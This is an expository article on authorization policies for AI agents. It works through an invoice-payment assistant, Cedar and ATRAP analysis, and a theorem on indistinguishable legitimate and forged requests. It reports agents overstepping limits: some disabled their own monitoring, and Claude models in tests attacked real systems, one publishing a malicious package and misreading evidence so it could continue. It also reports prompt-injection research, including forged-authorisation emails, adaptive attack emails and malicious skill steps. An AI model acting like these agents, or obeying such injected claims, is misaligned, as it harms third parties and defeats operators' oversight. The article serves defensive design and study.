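The first policy is not resistant, because a reviewer with both nationalities can get access by hiding the Austrian one. The second policy is resistant because it gives the same reviewer access even when both nationalities are disclosed, but this breaks the organisation's conflict-of-interest rule. Resistance guarantees only that hiding facts does not help, so the organisation still has to check that the policy makes the right decision when all the facts are present.

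Griesmayer and Morisset's tool, ATRAP, searches for a counterexample to resistance and, if there is none, tries to build a proof. Checking every request directly would be hopeless. With 193 member states of the United Nations, there are 2^193 possible sets of nationalities. ATRAP reduces the work in two ways:

1. It replaces all values that the policy does not mention with a single new value. For the policy that denies Austrians, only "Austrian" and "other" remain, which leaves four possible requests.
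2. It compares each request only with those that lack exactly one of its pairs. If hiding several facts turns a refusal into permission, then hiding one of them must do so at some step along the way. With k pairs, this cuts the number of comparisons from as many as 2^k × 2^k to at most 2^k × k.

For the policy that denies Austrians, ATRAP returns a request with "other" alone, which the policy allows, and a request with both values, which it denies.

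ATRAP proves resistance by examining how the policy is built. For example, a policy that can never allow anything is resistant, and joining two resistant policies with PTaCL's "and" gives another resistant policy. The policy that allows French citizens has one simple target and uses no negation, so Theorem 6 applies. ATRAP writes out the argument as a proof that Isabelle can check.

The search found 252 of 300 randomly generated policies to be resistant. Because the policies are random, this result is weak evidence of how common the weakness is in real ones. ATRAP proved resistance for all 957 resistant policies in its simplest test group but for only 503 of 861 in a group of larger policies, so a failed proof attempt does not show that a policy is vulnerable.

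PTaCL, as ATRAP uses it, cannot compare numbers, so "amount at most 500" would need a separate target for every amount. An SMT solver can handle the invoice rules directly. It compares two copies of the policy, as in the check on managers' approvals, but here the second copy lacks one or more of the attributes.

### The invoice rules with facts missing

With four tiers, the natural requirement is that withholding facts never leads to a milder tier. If a is the full attribute record and a′ is what remains after someone withholds part of it, then for every call c

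P(c, a′) ≥ P(c, a)

where ≥ means "at least as strict as". Suppose the engine skips any rule that needs a missing attribute, and the company has adopted the repaired R2, which covers only amounts above 500 euros. Hiding one fact at a time then has these effects:

| Hidden fact | Payment | Tier with the fact | Tier without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payee is known | pay(320, NL-4471) | Run | Wait |
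| A manager has approved | pay(4200, DE-9038) | Run and notify | Wait |
| This is a test environment | pay(320, FR-7001), unregistered payee | Run | Wait |
| The payee has a fraud flag | pay(320, FR-2256) | Refuse | Run |

An attacker can benefit here only by hiding the fraud flag. Under the original R2, hiding an approval could also help, but the repair prevents this outside the test environment.

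"Strictest wins" is partly why withholding a fact can lower the tier. Skipping rules leaves fewer that apply, and the strictest tier among those is never stricter than before. Hiding facts can therefore raise the tier only if no rule is left and the payment waits by default. If every payment instead started at "refuse", each rule could only relax that tier, and the mildest applicable tier won, losing a rule could never make the result milder.

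Rules triggered by bad facts, such as a fraud flag or a second employer, therefore stop protecting the company when the fact is missing. Rules that relax the tier because of good facts, such as a registration or an approval, fall back to stricter treatment. The company can turn R3 into a rule of this kind by having the fraud service return "clear" or "flagged" for every account, and writing:

| Rule | Condition | Tier |
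|---|---|---|
| R3, rewritten | The fraud check has not returned "clear" | Refuse |

Unlike the other rules, the rewritten R3 applies when its attribute is missing, so the payment to FR-2256 is refused whether or not the engine receives the flag.

With this protection, the assistant cannot pay anyone, including the regular paper supplier, when the fraud service is down. The company could instead keep the old R3 and add "the fraud check returned clear" to R1, R2 and R4, so that payments wait for a person during an outage. Hiding the flag on a flagged payment would then move it from "refuse" to "wait", which is still milder, but a reviewer could see that the fraud result was missing. A long outage would also fill the approval queue, and a developer who forgot to add the condition to R4 would leave test payments exposed.

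Some good facts are also hard to obtain. To replace "she works for B" with "she works for no competitor", company A would need a source with a complete list of the user's employers. A statement from the user would be no more reliable than the incomplete list she could have sent before.

### Missing attributes in Cedar

Cedar skips any policy whose evaluation fails. This is harmless to security when the policy is a permit. For example, a policy in Cedar's *Policy examples* lets people view resources belonging to their own department, and it grants nothing to someone whose record has no department. But skipping a forbid policy removes a prohibition. If the record for FR-2256 has no fraudFlag attribute, R3 fails to evaluate, so Cedar skips it and the 320-euro payment runs under R1.

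*Cedar: Avoiding the cracks* (One Cloud Please, 2023) describes a similar case. One policy permits connections to every endpoint, and another forbids connections to the administrators' endpoint unless context.viaAdminNetwork is true. When a call comes from elsewhere, the application omits that key instead of setting it to false. The forbid policy then fails to evaluate on the calls it should stop, so Cedar allows them.

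Cedar's designers decided against denying every request for which any policy fails, because an application that worked well with 100 policies might refuse everything once someone added a faulty 101st. Cedar's response lists the policies that failed, so the application can still decide to refuse. For the purchasing assistant, the gateway would have to check that list after every query.

#### What schema validation prevents

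A schema can declare each attribute as required or optional, and each choice causes different problems. The invoice schema declares fraudFlag as required, so the validator accepts a policy that reads the flag without first checking that it exists. If the application leaves the flag out, the account data no longer fits the schema and the policy fails. Cedar's tools would catch this, but only if the application uses them.

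If the schema declares fraudFlag as optional, the validator rejects the original R3 and requires a test with "has", Cedar's operator for checking that an attribute exists. An author might respond with this policy:

```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when { resource has fraudFlag && resource.fraudFlag };
```

The policy passes validation and no longer causes an error when the flag is missing. But its condition is then false, so it forbids nothing and the payment still runs. The safe version reverses the test:

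```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
unless { resource has fraudFlag && !resource.fraudFlag };
```

This policy forbids the payment unless the flag exists and is false. The validator accepts both versions because each handles the missing attribute without an error. Using the validator can lead an author to consider what happens when the attribute is missing, but it cannot determine which outcome the company wants. The check for resistance can determine this, because it would return the missing flag as a counterexample to the first version.

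Validation also leaves some errors possible even when all attributes are declared correctly, such as when the data does not include the account at all. R1, R2 and R3 in the original invoice policies would then all fail. Outside the test environment, only the default policy would still apply, so a payment to a flagged payee would wait for a person instead of being refused.

An error also occurs when a sum is too large for Cedar's 64-bit numbers. Suppose a forbid policy adds the new amount to a running total and blocks the payment if the sum exceeds a limit. A large enough amount would make the addition fail, and Cedar would skip the policy. Writing the limit as a condition of a permit policy avoids this, because a permit policy that is skipped can't allow the payment.

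#### Missing facts in tools for agents

Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* describes a component that evaluates Cedar policies before each tool call an agent makes. The component denies the call whenever evaluation fails, a behaviour that Cedar's designers rejected as a general default. However, a developer can configure it to let a call proceed if the code that gathers the attributes fails.

Denying on errors does not help when a policy handles a missing value without raising an error, as the first version of R3 with "has" does. The documentation therefore advises developers to permit deployments to a list of named environments, such as "staging" and "dev", instead of forbidding them to "production". A rule against "production" lets the call through if the environment is missing or written differently, such as "prod".

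An agent's history can go missing too. AgentCore now offers temporal policies, whose conditions refer to earlier events in the same session. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives an example that forbids a transfer after more than three transfer requests within five minutes. The caller supplies the session identifier, so the caller can reset the count by starting a new session. AWS warns that the limit is therefore "not a security control against a determined caller". In the new session, no attribute is missing and the policy evaluates without an error, but the count is too low, much as the list of employers was incomplete after the user removed B.

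Another of AWS's examples permits a transfer only to an account that the agent looked up earlier in the session. Starting a new session does not help the caller, because the new history contains no lookup, so the gateway denies the transfer. The purchasing assistant's weekly limit is more like the count of transfers. Its running total has to include payments from every session, or the assistant could get around the limit by starting a new session after each 1,000 euros.

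## False context: who can write the facts a rule reads

An attribute can also be present but wrong. If a caller persuades the fraud team to clear FR-2256, even the rewritten R3 no longer stops pay(320, FR-2256), because the fraud check returns "clear".

A policy can be resistant to withholding, but no policy can use an attribute and be resistant to its falsification. Suppose an attacker can give one attribute any value, and let a and b be two attribute records that differ only in that attribute. If falsifying it never led to a milder tier, then changing a into b would give

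P(c, b) ≥ P(c, a)

and changing b into a would give

P(c, a) ≥ P(c, b)

The two tiers would have to be equal for every such pair, so the tier would not depend on the attribute. This argument does not apply to withholding, because a user who withholds a fact can only remove it, not replace it with a different one.

Some attributes can be forged in only one direction. If anyone may report an account for fraud but only the fraud team can clear one, a false report can raise the tier to "refuse" but never lower it. The report may delay a payment to a genuine supplier without releasing money to a criminal. The company therefore needs to know who can set each attribute, and to which values.

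### The writers of the invoice attributes

An attribute may come from a system the company trusts, from an outsider, or from the agent. Many have more than one possible writer:

| Attribute | Intended source | How an outsider could influence it | How the agent could influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | The tool call | By stating an amount on the invoice | By writing the tool call |
| Payee is known | The supplier register | By getting staff to register an account | By using a tool that adds suppliers |
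| Manager's approval | The approval system | By claiming in an email that a manager approved | By supplying the approval as an argument |
| Environment | A configuration setting | By breaking into the company's systems | By editing the file that holds the setting |
| Fraud flag | The fraud list | By persuading staff to clear an account | By using a tool that updates the list |

The last two columns depend on how the company builds the system. A claim in an email matters only if some person or program turns emails into approvals, and the agent can change the environment setting only if its tools can write to that file.

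Hiding a single fact helped an attacker in one of the four cases in the earlier table, the fraud flag. Falsifying one fact helps in all four. In these examples, the assistant is working with the real bank:

| False fact | Payment | Tier with the true value | Tier with the false value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payee is known | pay(320, FR-7001), unregistered payee | Wait | Run |
| A manager has approved | pay(4200, DE-9038) | Wait | Run and notify |
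| This is a test environment | pay(9000, FR-7001), unregistered payee | Wait | Run |
| The payee has no fraud flag | pay(320, FR-2256) | Refuse | Run |

This table omits the amount because the bank pays whatever the call specifies. The amount therefore matches the payment, provided the engine and the bank interpret it the same way. It can still differ from what the company owes, which R1 does not check because it only limits how much leaves the account.

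Even a trusted system protects an attribute only against direct changes. If a clerk copies account numbers from suppliers' emails into the register, anyone who can send a convincing email has some influence over "payee is known". Surapani and colleagues therefore keep separate records of who passed authority to whom and where content came from. A mailbox appears in both, because an agent needs permission to open it and the messages inside may come from anyone. Similarly, the clerk's login is evidence that the clerk was entitled to change the register, but it provides no information about the email the clerk relied on.

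### A risk level that travels with the request

Some designs put attributes in the request, so that every tool receives the same description of who is calling and why. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as an extension of the Model Context Protocol. Each request carries a "security context" that includes the session, the calling agent's identity, the chain of people and agents who delegated the task, the sensitivity of the data, and a risk level such as low, medium, high or critical. The tool's service forwards this record to a policy engine, which permits the call, denies it, or permits it with conditions such as masking part of the result. In one of the paper's examples, a request can call a sensitive function only if its risk level is lower than "medium" and a verified person is among those who delegated the task.

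A rule can rely on some of these fields more than others. A registry verifies each participant before issuing an identity, and its records confirm the delegation chain. It is less clear where the risk level comes from. The protocol places it in the security context when a session starts, and the agent embeds it in each request, but neither step includes a specified component for assessing the risk.

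SMCP binds the context cryptographically to the session, which should expose later tampering. But the binding would also preserve a value that was wrong from the start. Nobody knows at the start of a session which calls the agent will make, so something has to update the level if it is to describe the current call. That could be the agent itself, since it builds the request.

Suppose the company let payments run whenever the risk level was "low". If the agent supplied the level, the model would be choosing the tier for its own actions, and a forged invoice could get a payment through just by causing the model to label it "low". An SMT solver could still prove that payments labelled high-risk never run, but not that the labels were correct. Having the gateway compute the level from the amount, the register and the fraud list would be safer, though the policy could then read those attributes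 directly.

### Sender names that anyone can take

Message senders could also be impersonated in OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent that takes instructions through messaging platforms and can run commands on its users' computers. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 security advisories that researchers filed against OpenClaw between January and April 2026, 13 of which concern this problem. The owner could restrict the agent to a list of approved senders, but the code checked the list against display names or handles, which users can change, as well as the fixed identifiers that platforms assign. The affected platforms include Telegram, Nextcloud Talk, Google Chat, Discord and iMessage.

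OpenClaw's developers intended the rule to let through a Telegram sender with a listed username, and a test confirmed that it did. The fix reversed that test's expected result. A formal proof could have gone wrong in the same way, by establishing that only senders with a listed username can instruct the agent.

A Telegram username can also identify the wrong person without any attack. If a trusted contact gives up a username, the next person to claim it inherits the contact's permission. OpenClaw's developers therefore removed matching by username and added a repair function that replaces each listed username with the numeric identifier of its account. If someone else has claimed the username before the function runs, the repair makes that person's permission permanent.

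The purchasing assistant would have the same weakness if R1 looked up the supplier's name as printed on the invoice, because whoever writes the invoice chooses the name. Looking up the account number is better, since the money goes to that account whatever name is on the invoice.

Of the other OpenClaw advisories, ten concern failures to verify that an incoming message came from the messaging platform. In four, text that outsiders could write, such as log headers or a chat channel's description, reached the model's context through a path that the developers had treated as a source of harmless information. The filter for shell commands inferred what a command would do from its text, but the computer could interpret the same text differently. A rule can rely on an argument only if the policy engine and the tool interpret it the same way.

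These advisories are good evidence that such weaknesses exist in released software and that developers working on different platforms made the same mistake. They do not show how often attackers exploited the weaknesses. OpenClaw's sudden popularity attracted unusual scrutiny, so its record may not be typical. The figure of 13 may be too low because the detailed breakdown covers 35 advisories about messaging channels, while the overview counts 119.

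### Emails that claim authorisation

An attacker can forge a name, but can also claim in an email that somebody has already given permission. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested how well email assistants and detection software handle such claims. They generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in only one clause. In one version, the clause claimed that the user, a manager or a company policy had already authorised the assistant to act. In the other, the clause was neutral, for example one that welcomed an automated reply. Neither version contained the phrases typical of prompt injection.

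Two Meta detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart. The score is the probability that a detector ranks a random email with the claim above a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The detectors look for suspicious wording and received only the email, so they could not check whether the claim was true. The result shows that screening for injection phrases does not detect false facts, but it does not measure how well the detectors find the attacks they were built for.

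The researchers then gave each email to an assistant that could send replies. The user had asked only for a summary in one condition and for a reply in the other. They compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign 70B, a version of the same model that Meta trained to resist prompt injection.

| Model | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, email with claim | Reply requested, neutral email | Reply requested, email with claim |
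|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign 70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The percentages show how often the assistant sent a reply. When the user had asked only for a summary, it should never have sent one. The false claim raised the rate by only three or four points, and most of the failures happened without the claim. These two models mainly failed to keep to what the user had asked for, and the training against injection made this failure worse.

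#### Attacks that adapt

The prepared emails worked far less often on Claude Sonnet 4.6, leading it to send an unauthorised reply in 0.67% of cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had a second copy of the model write new emails against it in 150 scenarios. The attacking copy had the assistant's system prompt, and after each failure it revised the email using feedback from a third model acting as judge. It had three independent series of up to 15 attempts per scenario, and in 96.7% of scenarios at least one attempt led to a reply.

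The repeated attempts explain only part of the difference, because the attacking model's first email already worked in 61.4% of cases. The main change was in which fact the email falsified. In the prepared emails, the sender claimed that permission existed, and the assistant recognised this as a third party's claim. The successful emails most often falsified the source of the permission, making it seem to come from the user. Some also falsified its date, making it appear to replace an earlier restriction.

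The best of these emails also worked on other models, without any changes:

| Model | Unauthorised replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% |

All of these models are old by late 2026. The assistant also had instructions to send emails when it judged this appropriate, without asking the user first. This would have made unauthorised replies more likely.

These experiments tested a model's judgement, not a policy engine. The user's restriction existed only as text in the model's input, and no other software checked the call. A rule that denied the email tool during a summary task would have stopped every one of these attacks, whatever the emails claimed. The figures are relevant to formal tiers when a rule takes its facts from the model. If the company had the model read the correspondence and set managerApproved, R2 would release up to 5,000 euros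 each time an email persuaded the model that a manager had approved.

A policy engine has an advantage against attacks that rely on arguments, such as the harm a delay would cause the user. Arguments have no effect on rules such as R1 to R4, so an attacker has to change one of the attributes. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this kind of attack on language models by instructing the attacking model to use arguments instead of invented permissions. It rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded in 79.0% of cases against GPT-5.2. The 79.0% figure is unreliable because the attacking model's messages often violated the instruction by stating that the user had agreed.

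#### One permission used for another request

A genuine approval can still be false context for a particular call. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague's message contained two requests, one for an internal action that the assistant's user had authorised, such as creating a ticket, and one for an email to an outside contact, which the user had not authorised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside email in 6% of scenarios, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2. When the user stated that outside communication needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the others. Although nobody had lied to the models, they had applied permission for one request to the other because both arrived together.

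Software can make this mistake too. The Cedar schema for the invoice rules declares managerApproved as true or false, which doesn't identify the payment the manager approved. If the gateway only checks whether the manager has approved anything for DE-9038 this week, an approval for 800 euros would also release a payment of 4,200 euros. The gateway has to match the approval to the exact amount and account in the call before it sets the attribute to true. Cedar's analysis cannot detect whether the gateway did this, because the policy receives a valid true or false either way.

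The researchers also tested what happens when a user delegates a task without spelling out its limits. In 300 scenarios about email, code, projects and finance, three models received one request that went beyond the delegation. With no earlier messages, they carried it out in 29.9% to 36.2% of cases. After one or more routine requests from the same sender, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only to about 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4. Earlier messages therefore help a model work out what the user meant. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that an attacker who shapes those messages could use the same effect to make the delegation seem broader than it is.

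### The same instruction under different policies

Whether an instruction is legitimate can depend on a fact outside the instruction. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SKILL-INJECT* using skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users install to teach an agent new tasks. A skill for editing presentations might include a step that backs up each file to a particular server. The agent should follow that step if the company has approved the server, but otherwise the step would give the company's documents to a stranger.

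The benchmark contains 41 instructions of this kind, which Schmotz and colleagues paired with tasks to make 126 test cases. They ran each case with no relevant policy, with a policy that authorised the action, and with one that warned against it. Without a policy, agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out the instruction in 41% of cases and those using Gemini 3 Flash did so in 79%. Most other models were above 50%. Schmotz and colleagues consider these cases ambiguous, so carrying out the instruction was not always a failure. The two conditions with a policy are more informative because the right answer is known.

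For three models, the researchers also tested what happened when the attacker could write a sentence in the skill's short description, which the agent loads before it starts work. The average rates were:

| Policy in the system prompt | Instruction only in the skill's text | Also in its description |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Action authorised | 43.1% | 50.1% |
| Action prohibited | 26.1% | 43.7% |

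A perfect agent would score 100% in the second row (authorised actions) and zero in the third (prohibited actions). These agents disobeyed prohibitions and ignored permissions, so their two scores differed by only 17 percentage points, and by about six when the attacker also wrote in the description.

A policy engine would do better where the company can write down what is allowed. It could compare the server's address with a list of approved destinations and get the same answer each time, regardless of the skill's description. But it would have to check the right attribute. In a separate comparison, contextual attacks succeeded 71.8% of the time when the harmful step was in a script bundled with the skill, and 53.8% when it was written in the instructions. In many cases, the agent ran the script without reading it. A rule that checked the script's name would have no more information than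 the agent did unless it also checked the connections the script opened.

Schmotz and colleagues themselves wrote the harmful steps in the skills and used models that are now old. Their results are evidence that agents handle conflicting authority poorly, but they don't measure how many published skills contain such steps.

### Facts that the agent writes

An agent influences its own attributes whenever it acts, because it chooses the arguments and order of its calls. The order determines any attribute based on history. For example, an AWS example policy permits a transfer only to an account looked up earlier in the session. The agent cannot forge the record of that lookup, but it can create a true record by making the lookup. If a forged invoice has persuaded the purchasing assistant to pay a criminal, the assistant can satisfy the rule by looking up the criminal's account first. The policy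 prevents transfers to accounts that the agent has never looked up, but it does not establish that the lookup supported the payment.

An agent's memory and files can preserve a false claim without its source. Suppose the assistant reads in an email that invoices from DE-9038 have standing approval, and saves this claim in its notes on suppliers. A month later, a different task loads the note without the email, and the claim looks like the company's own information. If the gateway sets managerApproved from those notes, an outsider has written the attribute through the agent. R4 has the same risk if the assistant can edit the file that contains the environment setting, even for an innocent reason such as fixing a failed connection.

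An agent may also infer a permission that nobody gave. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two OpenAI incidents in which agents treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

### A false environment without an attacker

R4 assumes that the environment setting is correct. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes incidents in which such a fact was wrong. Claude models were taking security tests that required them to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve secret information. They were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In four incidents, comprising seven test runs, the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

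The false information came from the people who set up the tests, who believed it, and not from an attacker. Nobody corrected it during runs that lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The instructions also did not specify which systems were in scope. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was in scope, because the model could reach its systems and it shared the fictional target's name. An environment attribute records whether a system is real, but not whether the agent may attack it.

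In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It later judged this explanation too simple. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the tool outputs from the incident one at a time, they classified 79% as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning in only three cases.

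Anthropic then edited the evidence in the transcript and restarted the model from points within it. When the model was about to commit to uploading the package, stronger signs of a real system made it acknowledge more often that the target might be real, in about 88% of runs instead of 11%. The share of runs in which it went ahead with actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. When the evidence included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

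The false statement in the instructions was therefore only part of the cause. Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and was willing to risk harm to complete the task. Explicitly correcting the false statement about the environment helped, but the model did not reliably correct it from the surrounding evidence.

The model was also unreliable on this fact when asked directly. After Anthropic paused the transcript and asked about real-world effects, the model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, and in 27% when told that its answer would stay private. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which checks models' written reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Other monitors that block actions as they happen would have caught it. A check that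 relies on the agent's description of its environment repeats the agent's mistake, whether the check is a language model or a Cedar policy.

These four incidents are stronger evidence than a benchmark in one respect, because the systems and the damage were real. But they are weak evidence of how often such incidents happen. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe, and all four occurred in tests that instructed a model to carry out a cyberattack, without the safeguards used in Anthropic's released products. The analysis of causes is less certain than the record of what the models did, because it relies on edited transcripts, grading by other models, and written reasoning that may not reflect how a model reached its decision.

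The "test" setting that R4 reads records what an administrator intended, but the danger depends on which bank the payment tool can reach. The gateway could instead derive the environment attribute from the address and credentials that the tool will use for the call. Then, if someone connects the test system to the real bank by mistake, the attribute changes and R4 no longer applies.

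## Why no rule can separate cases that look the same

A rule can use the payment tool's address to tell the test environment from the real one because the test bank and the real bank have different addresses. If the two banks shared an address and credentials, no rule could separate them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian stated this limit as a theorem about agents under attack. The theorem applies to any policy, whether a policy engine, a language model or a coin toss makes the decision.

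### One email, two situations

Suppose an employee emails the purchasing assistant to ask for a travel refund of 3,000 euros and adds that the department head has approved it. The mail server confirms who sent the message, and payroll records confirm the account number. If the head approved the refund, it was in a conversation that nobody recorded. Either the head agreed or the employee made it up.

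The theorem describes such cases with these parts:

| Part | Meaning | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| w | A world state, meaning everything that is true when the agent has to decide | Includes whether the head approved |
| V | The verification available to the agent, including its budget | Checks on the sender and the account |
| z(w) | The verified evidence in that state | The sender's identity, the account number |
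| u(w) | The remaining, unverified information | The claim that the head approved |
| ok(w, a) | 1 if action a is appropriate in state w, otherwise 0 | 1 if the head approved, 0 if not |

The agent's observation is the pair O(w) = (z(w), u(w)). It contains all the information the agent has when it decides, including its memory, the history of the task, the output of its tools and the results of any checks. A policy π gives the probability π(o, a) that the agent executes action a when its observation is o.

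The theorem concerns two states, w⁺ and w⁻, that meet four conditions:

1. The action is appropriate in the first state, so ok(w⁺, a) = 1.
2. It is inappropriate in the second, so ok(w⁻, a) = 0.
3. An attacker can produce the unverified information in w⁻ by changing only inputs that attackers control, and the verified evidence does not rule that information out.
4. Both states give the same observation, so O(w⁺) = O(w⁻).

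The refund email meets all four conditions. The employee can write the false claim without help, and nothing on the mail server or in the payroll records contradicts it.

### The proof

Both states produce the same observation o. The policy's only input is o, so it executes action a with the same probability, p = π(o, a), in both states.

- In w⁻, the chance of executing the attack is p.
- In w⁺, the chance of blocking the legitimate action is 1 − p.

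The two chances add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more.

A Cedar policy always gives the same answer to the same request, so p is either 0 or 1. It therefore allows every refund of this kind, including the invented ones, or none of them. Choosing at random only splits the error between rejecting genuine refunds and allowing invented ones. With p = 0.5, half the genuine refunds fail, and a dishonest employee who can send the request five times has a 97% chance of getting the money at least once.

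The arithmetic does not depend on the third condition. It is the same whether an employee lies or sincerely misremembers a conversation. The condition matters for security because it means someone can create w⁻ on purpose, as often as they like.

The earlier argument about false attributes showed that a policy can't both use a forgeable attribute and resist its falsification. If a company ignores such attributes for that reason, the theorem implies that it also blocks everyone whose claim is true.

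### Cases that differ a little

Forged emails rarely match genuine ones exactly, and even small differences help tell them apart. Suppose genuine and forged requests each produce observations according to a probability distribution. The total variation distance d between the two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of observations. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

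According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), the Neyman-Pearson lemma implies that any test for telling two distributions apart must sometimes err unless they have essentially no overlap. For a policy that has to choose between executing and blocking, this gives

chance of executing an attack + chance of blocking a genuine request ≥ 1 − d

The theorem is the case d = 0. Suppose instead that 30% of forged refund emails contain a mistake that genuine ones never contain. Then d is 0.3, and the chance of blocking a genuine request plus the chance of paying a forged one is at least 0.7. A rule that blocks emails with the mistake and pays the rest reaches that minimum, since it blocks no genuine requests and pays 70% of the forged ones. It will do worse once the forgers notice which emails fail.

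*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) uses the same distance to reach a narrower result. A language model processes trusted instructions and untrusted text through shared internal representations. If the representations of the two overlap, no mechanism that uses only those representations can always identify which text came from a trusted source. This limit does not apply to a policy engine that gets the source from elsewhere, such as the mail server. But Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem still applies if the mail server returns the same information in both states, as it does for the refund.

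### Whether such pairs exist

The theorem applies only when a matching pair exists. It does not show that one exists in any particular deployment, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state. If the assistant can query a system where the department head records approvals, the two refund states produce different observations and the theorem no longer applies to them.

A corollary covers every verification method the agent might use. If each method leaves at least one matching pair for some action, then every policy faces the trade-off for at least one action, whichever method the company picks. This condition is again an assumption that someone has to check for the specific deployment.

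This explains an apparent conflict with Siu and colleagues, who present their four properties as a way to resolve the trade-off between security and usefulness. Their oracle functions would supply the facts that a matching pair lacks, such as who gave the instruction that led to a deletion. Perfect oracles would make it possible to tell the legitimate deletion from the attack, but with today's imperfect substitutes the two will sometimes still look the same.

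Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue informally that matching pairs will become more common as agents act more independently. An attacker can invent any number of contexts, while each verification method covers only some kinds of claim. One of their examples is an email asking the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. Confirming serves the user if that is true, but the assistant may have no way to find out before it must answer.

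Much of business can avoid this problem by relying on authoritative records. Companies already keep them for suppliers, orders, deliveries and approvals, largely because people lied about these things long before there were AI agents. A company can also change what counts as appropriate. If a refund is valid only once the head has recorded the approval, an unrecorded conversation no longer justifies payment. Both refund states then have the label 0, so a rule no longer has to separate them, and no new check on what was said in the conversation is needed. This creates some extra work for employees, and a few honest requests will wait because the head forgot to record the approval.

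Even with records, some pairs of cases still look the same. A register can show that a delivery arrived but not that the boxes contained the right paper, and a manager may have recorded an approval after being deceived. Still, for payments the reply seems stronger than the prediction, because a payment depends on fairly few facts and the company decides which of them count. The prediction is more convincing for an assistant that handles general correspondence, where almost any fact could be relevant.

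Nobody appears to have counted how often matching pairs occur in either setting. The high success rates of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's adaptive emails do not show how common such pairs are, because many of those emails forged a message from the user. Software that tracked what the user had actually written could have exposed the forgery, so those cases looked the same only to the model.

### Where the label comes from

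The theorem takes the label ok(w, a) as given. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian take their account of what makes an action appropriate from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy set out in Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). The theory defines privacy as information flowing in ways that fit the norms of the social setting, such as medicine, education or friendship, rather than as secrecy.

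Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, says a complete norm specifies five things: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", which is the condition under which the information may flow. For instance, a tax authority may require people to reveal their earnings, but a colleague who asks for the same information breaks a norm, because the recipient and the condition are different.

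Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the five parameters from disclosing information to taking any action. The transmission principle becomes the authority on which the agent acts, and the refund email supplies a false value for it. This helps identify what an attacker might falsify. The proof needs only a label, so someone who rejects contextual integrity can still accept the theorem.

A deeper objection is that a rule may not be able to capture what is appropriate. Nissenbaum prefers the word "norm" to "rule" because rules tend to be explicit and to come from an authority, whereas norms may be unspoken, approximate and vary between cultures. Diamantis's *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* cites several critics who find the theory indeterminate. One of them, James Rule, doubts that conscientious analysts would reach the same conclusion given the same facts.

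If Rule is right, verification has a limit that the refund theorem does not describe. The theorem concerns missing evidence, which a phone call to the department head would supply. But suppose the head did approve the refund, for a flight the employee missed because of a family emergency, and the travel policy excludes missed flights. Everyone may know all the facts and still disagree about whether the company should pay.

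Attempts to write norms down have partly succeeded. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) expressed "some aspects" of the theory in a formal logic. Its norms can refer to whom information is about, how it travels, and what happened before or must happen afterwards, which covers much of what a privacy policy needs. A company has an easier task than a privacy theorist because it can decide that refunds need a recorded approval and don't cover missed flights. These rules make the label definite, though they may not match what employees or managers consider right.

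How much this matters depends on the action. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and judge 125 actions by coding agents. The reviewers' agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Three personas of a model are a poor substitute for three people, and Turan chose mostly difficult cases. Turan also excludes matters such as banking fraud, where the truth usually emerges in time. Whether the department head approved a refund is also a matter of this kind.

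### What asking a person changes

The theorem allows only two outcomes, execute and block, while the invoice rules have four tiers. "Run and notify" still executes the payment, so it helps only if someone reads the notice while the bank can still return the money.

Under "wait for human approval", a reviewer who reads the same email as the assistant and checks nothing else has the same observation, so the theorem applies to the reviewer too. The reviewer can do better by finding out something new, for example by phoning the department head. Asking a person is therefore another form of verification, which takes time and effort and can produce errors.

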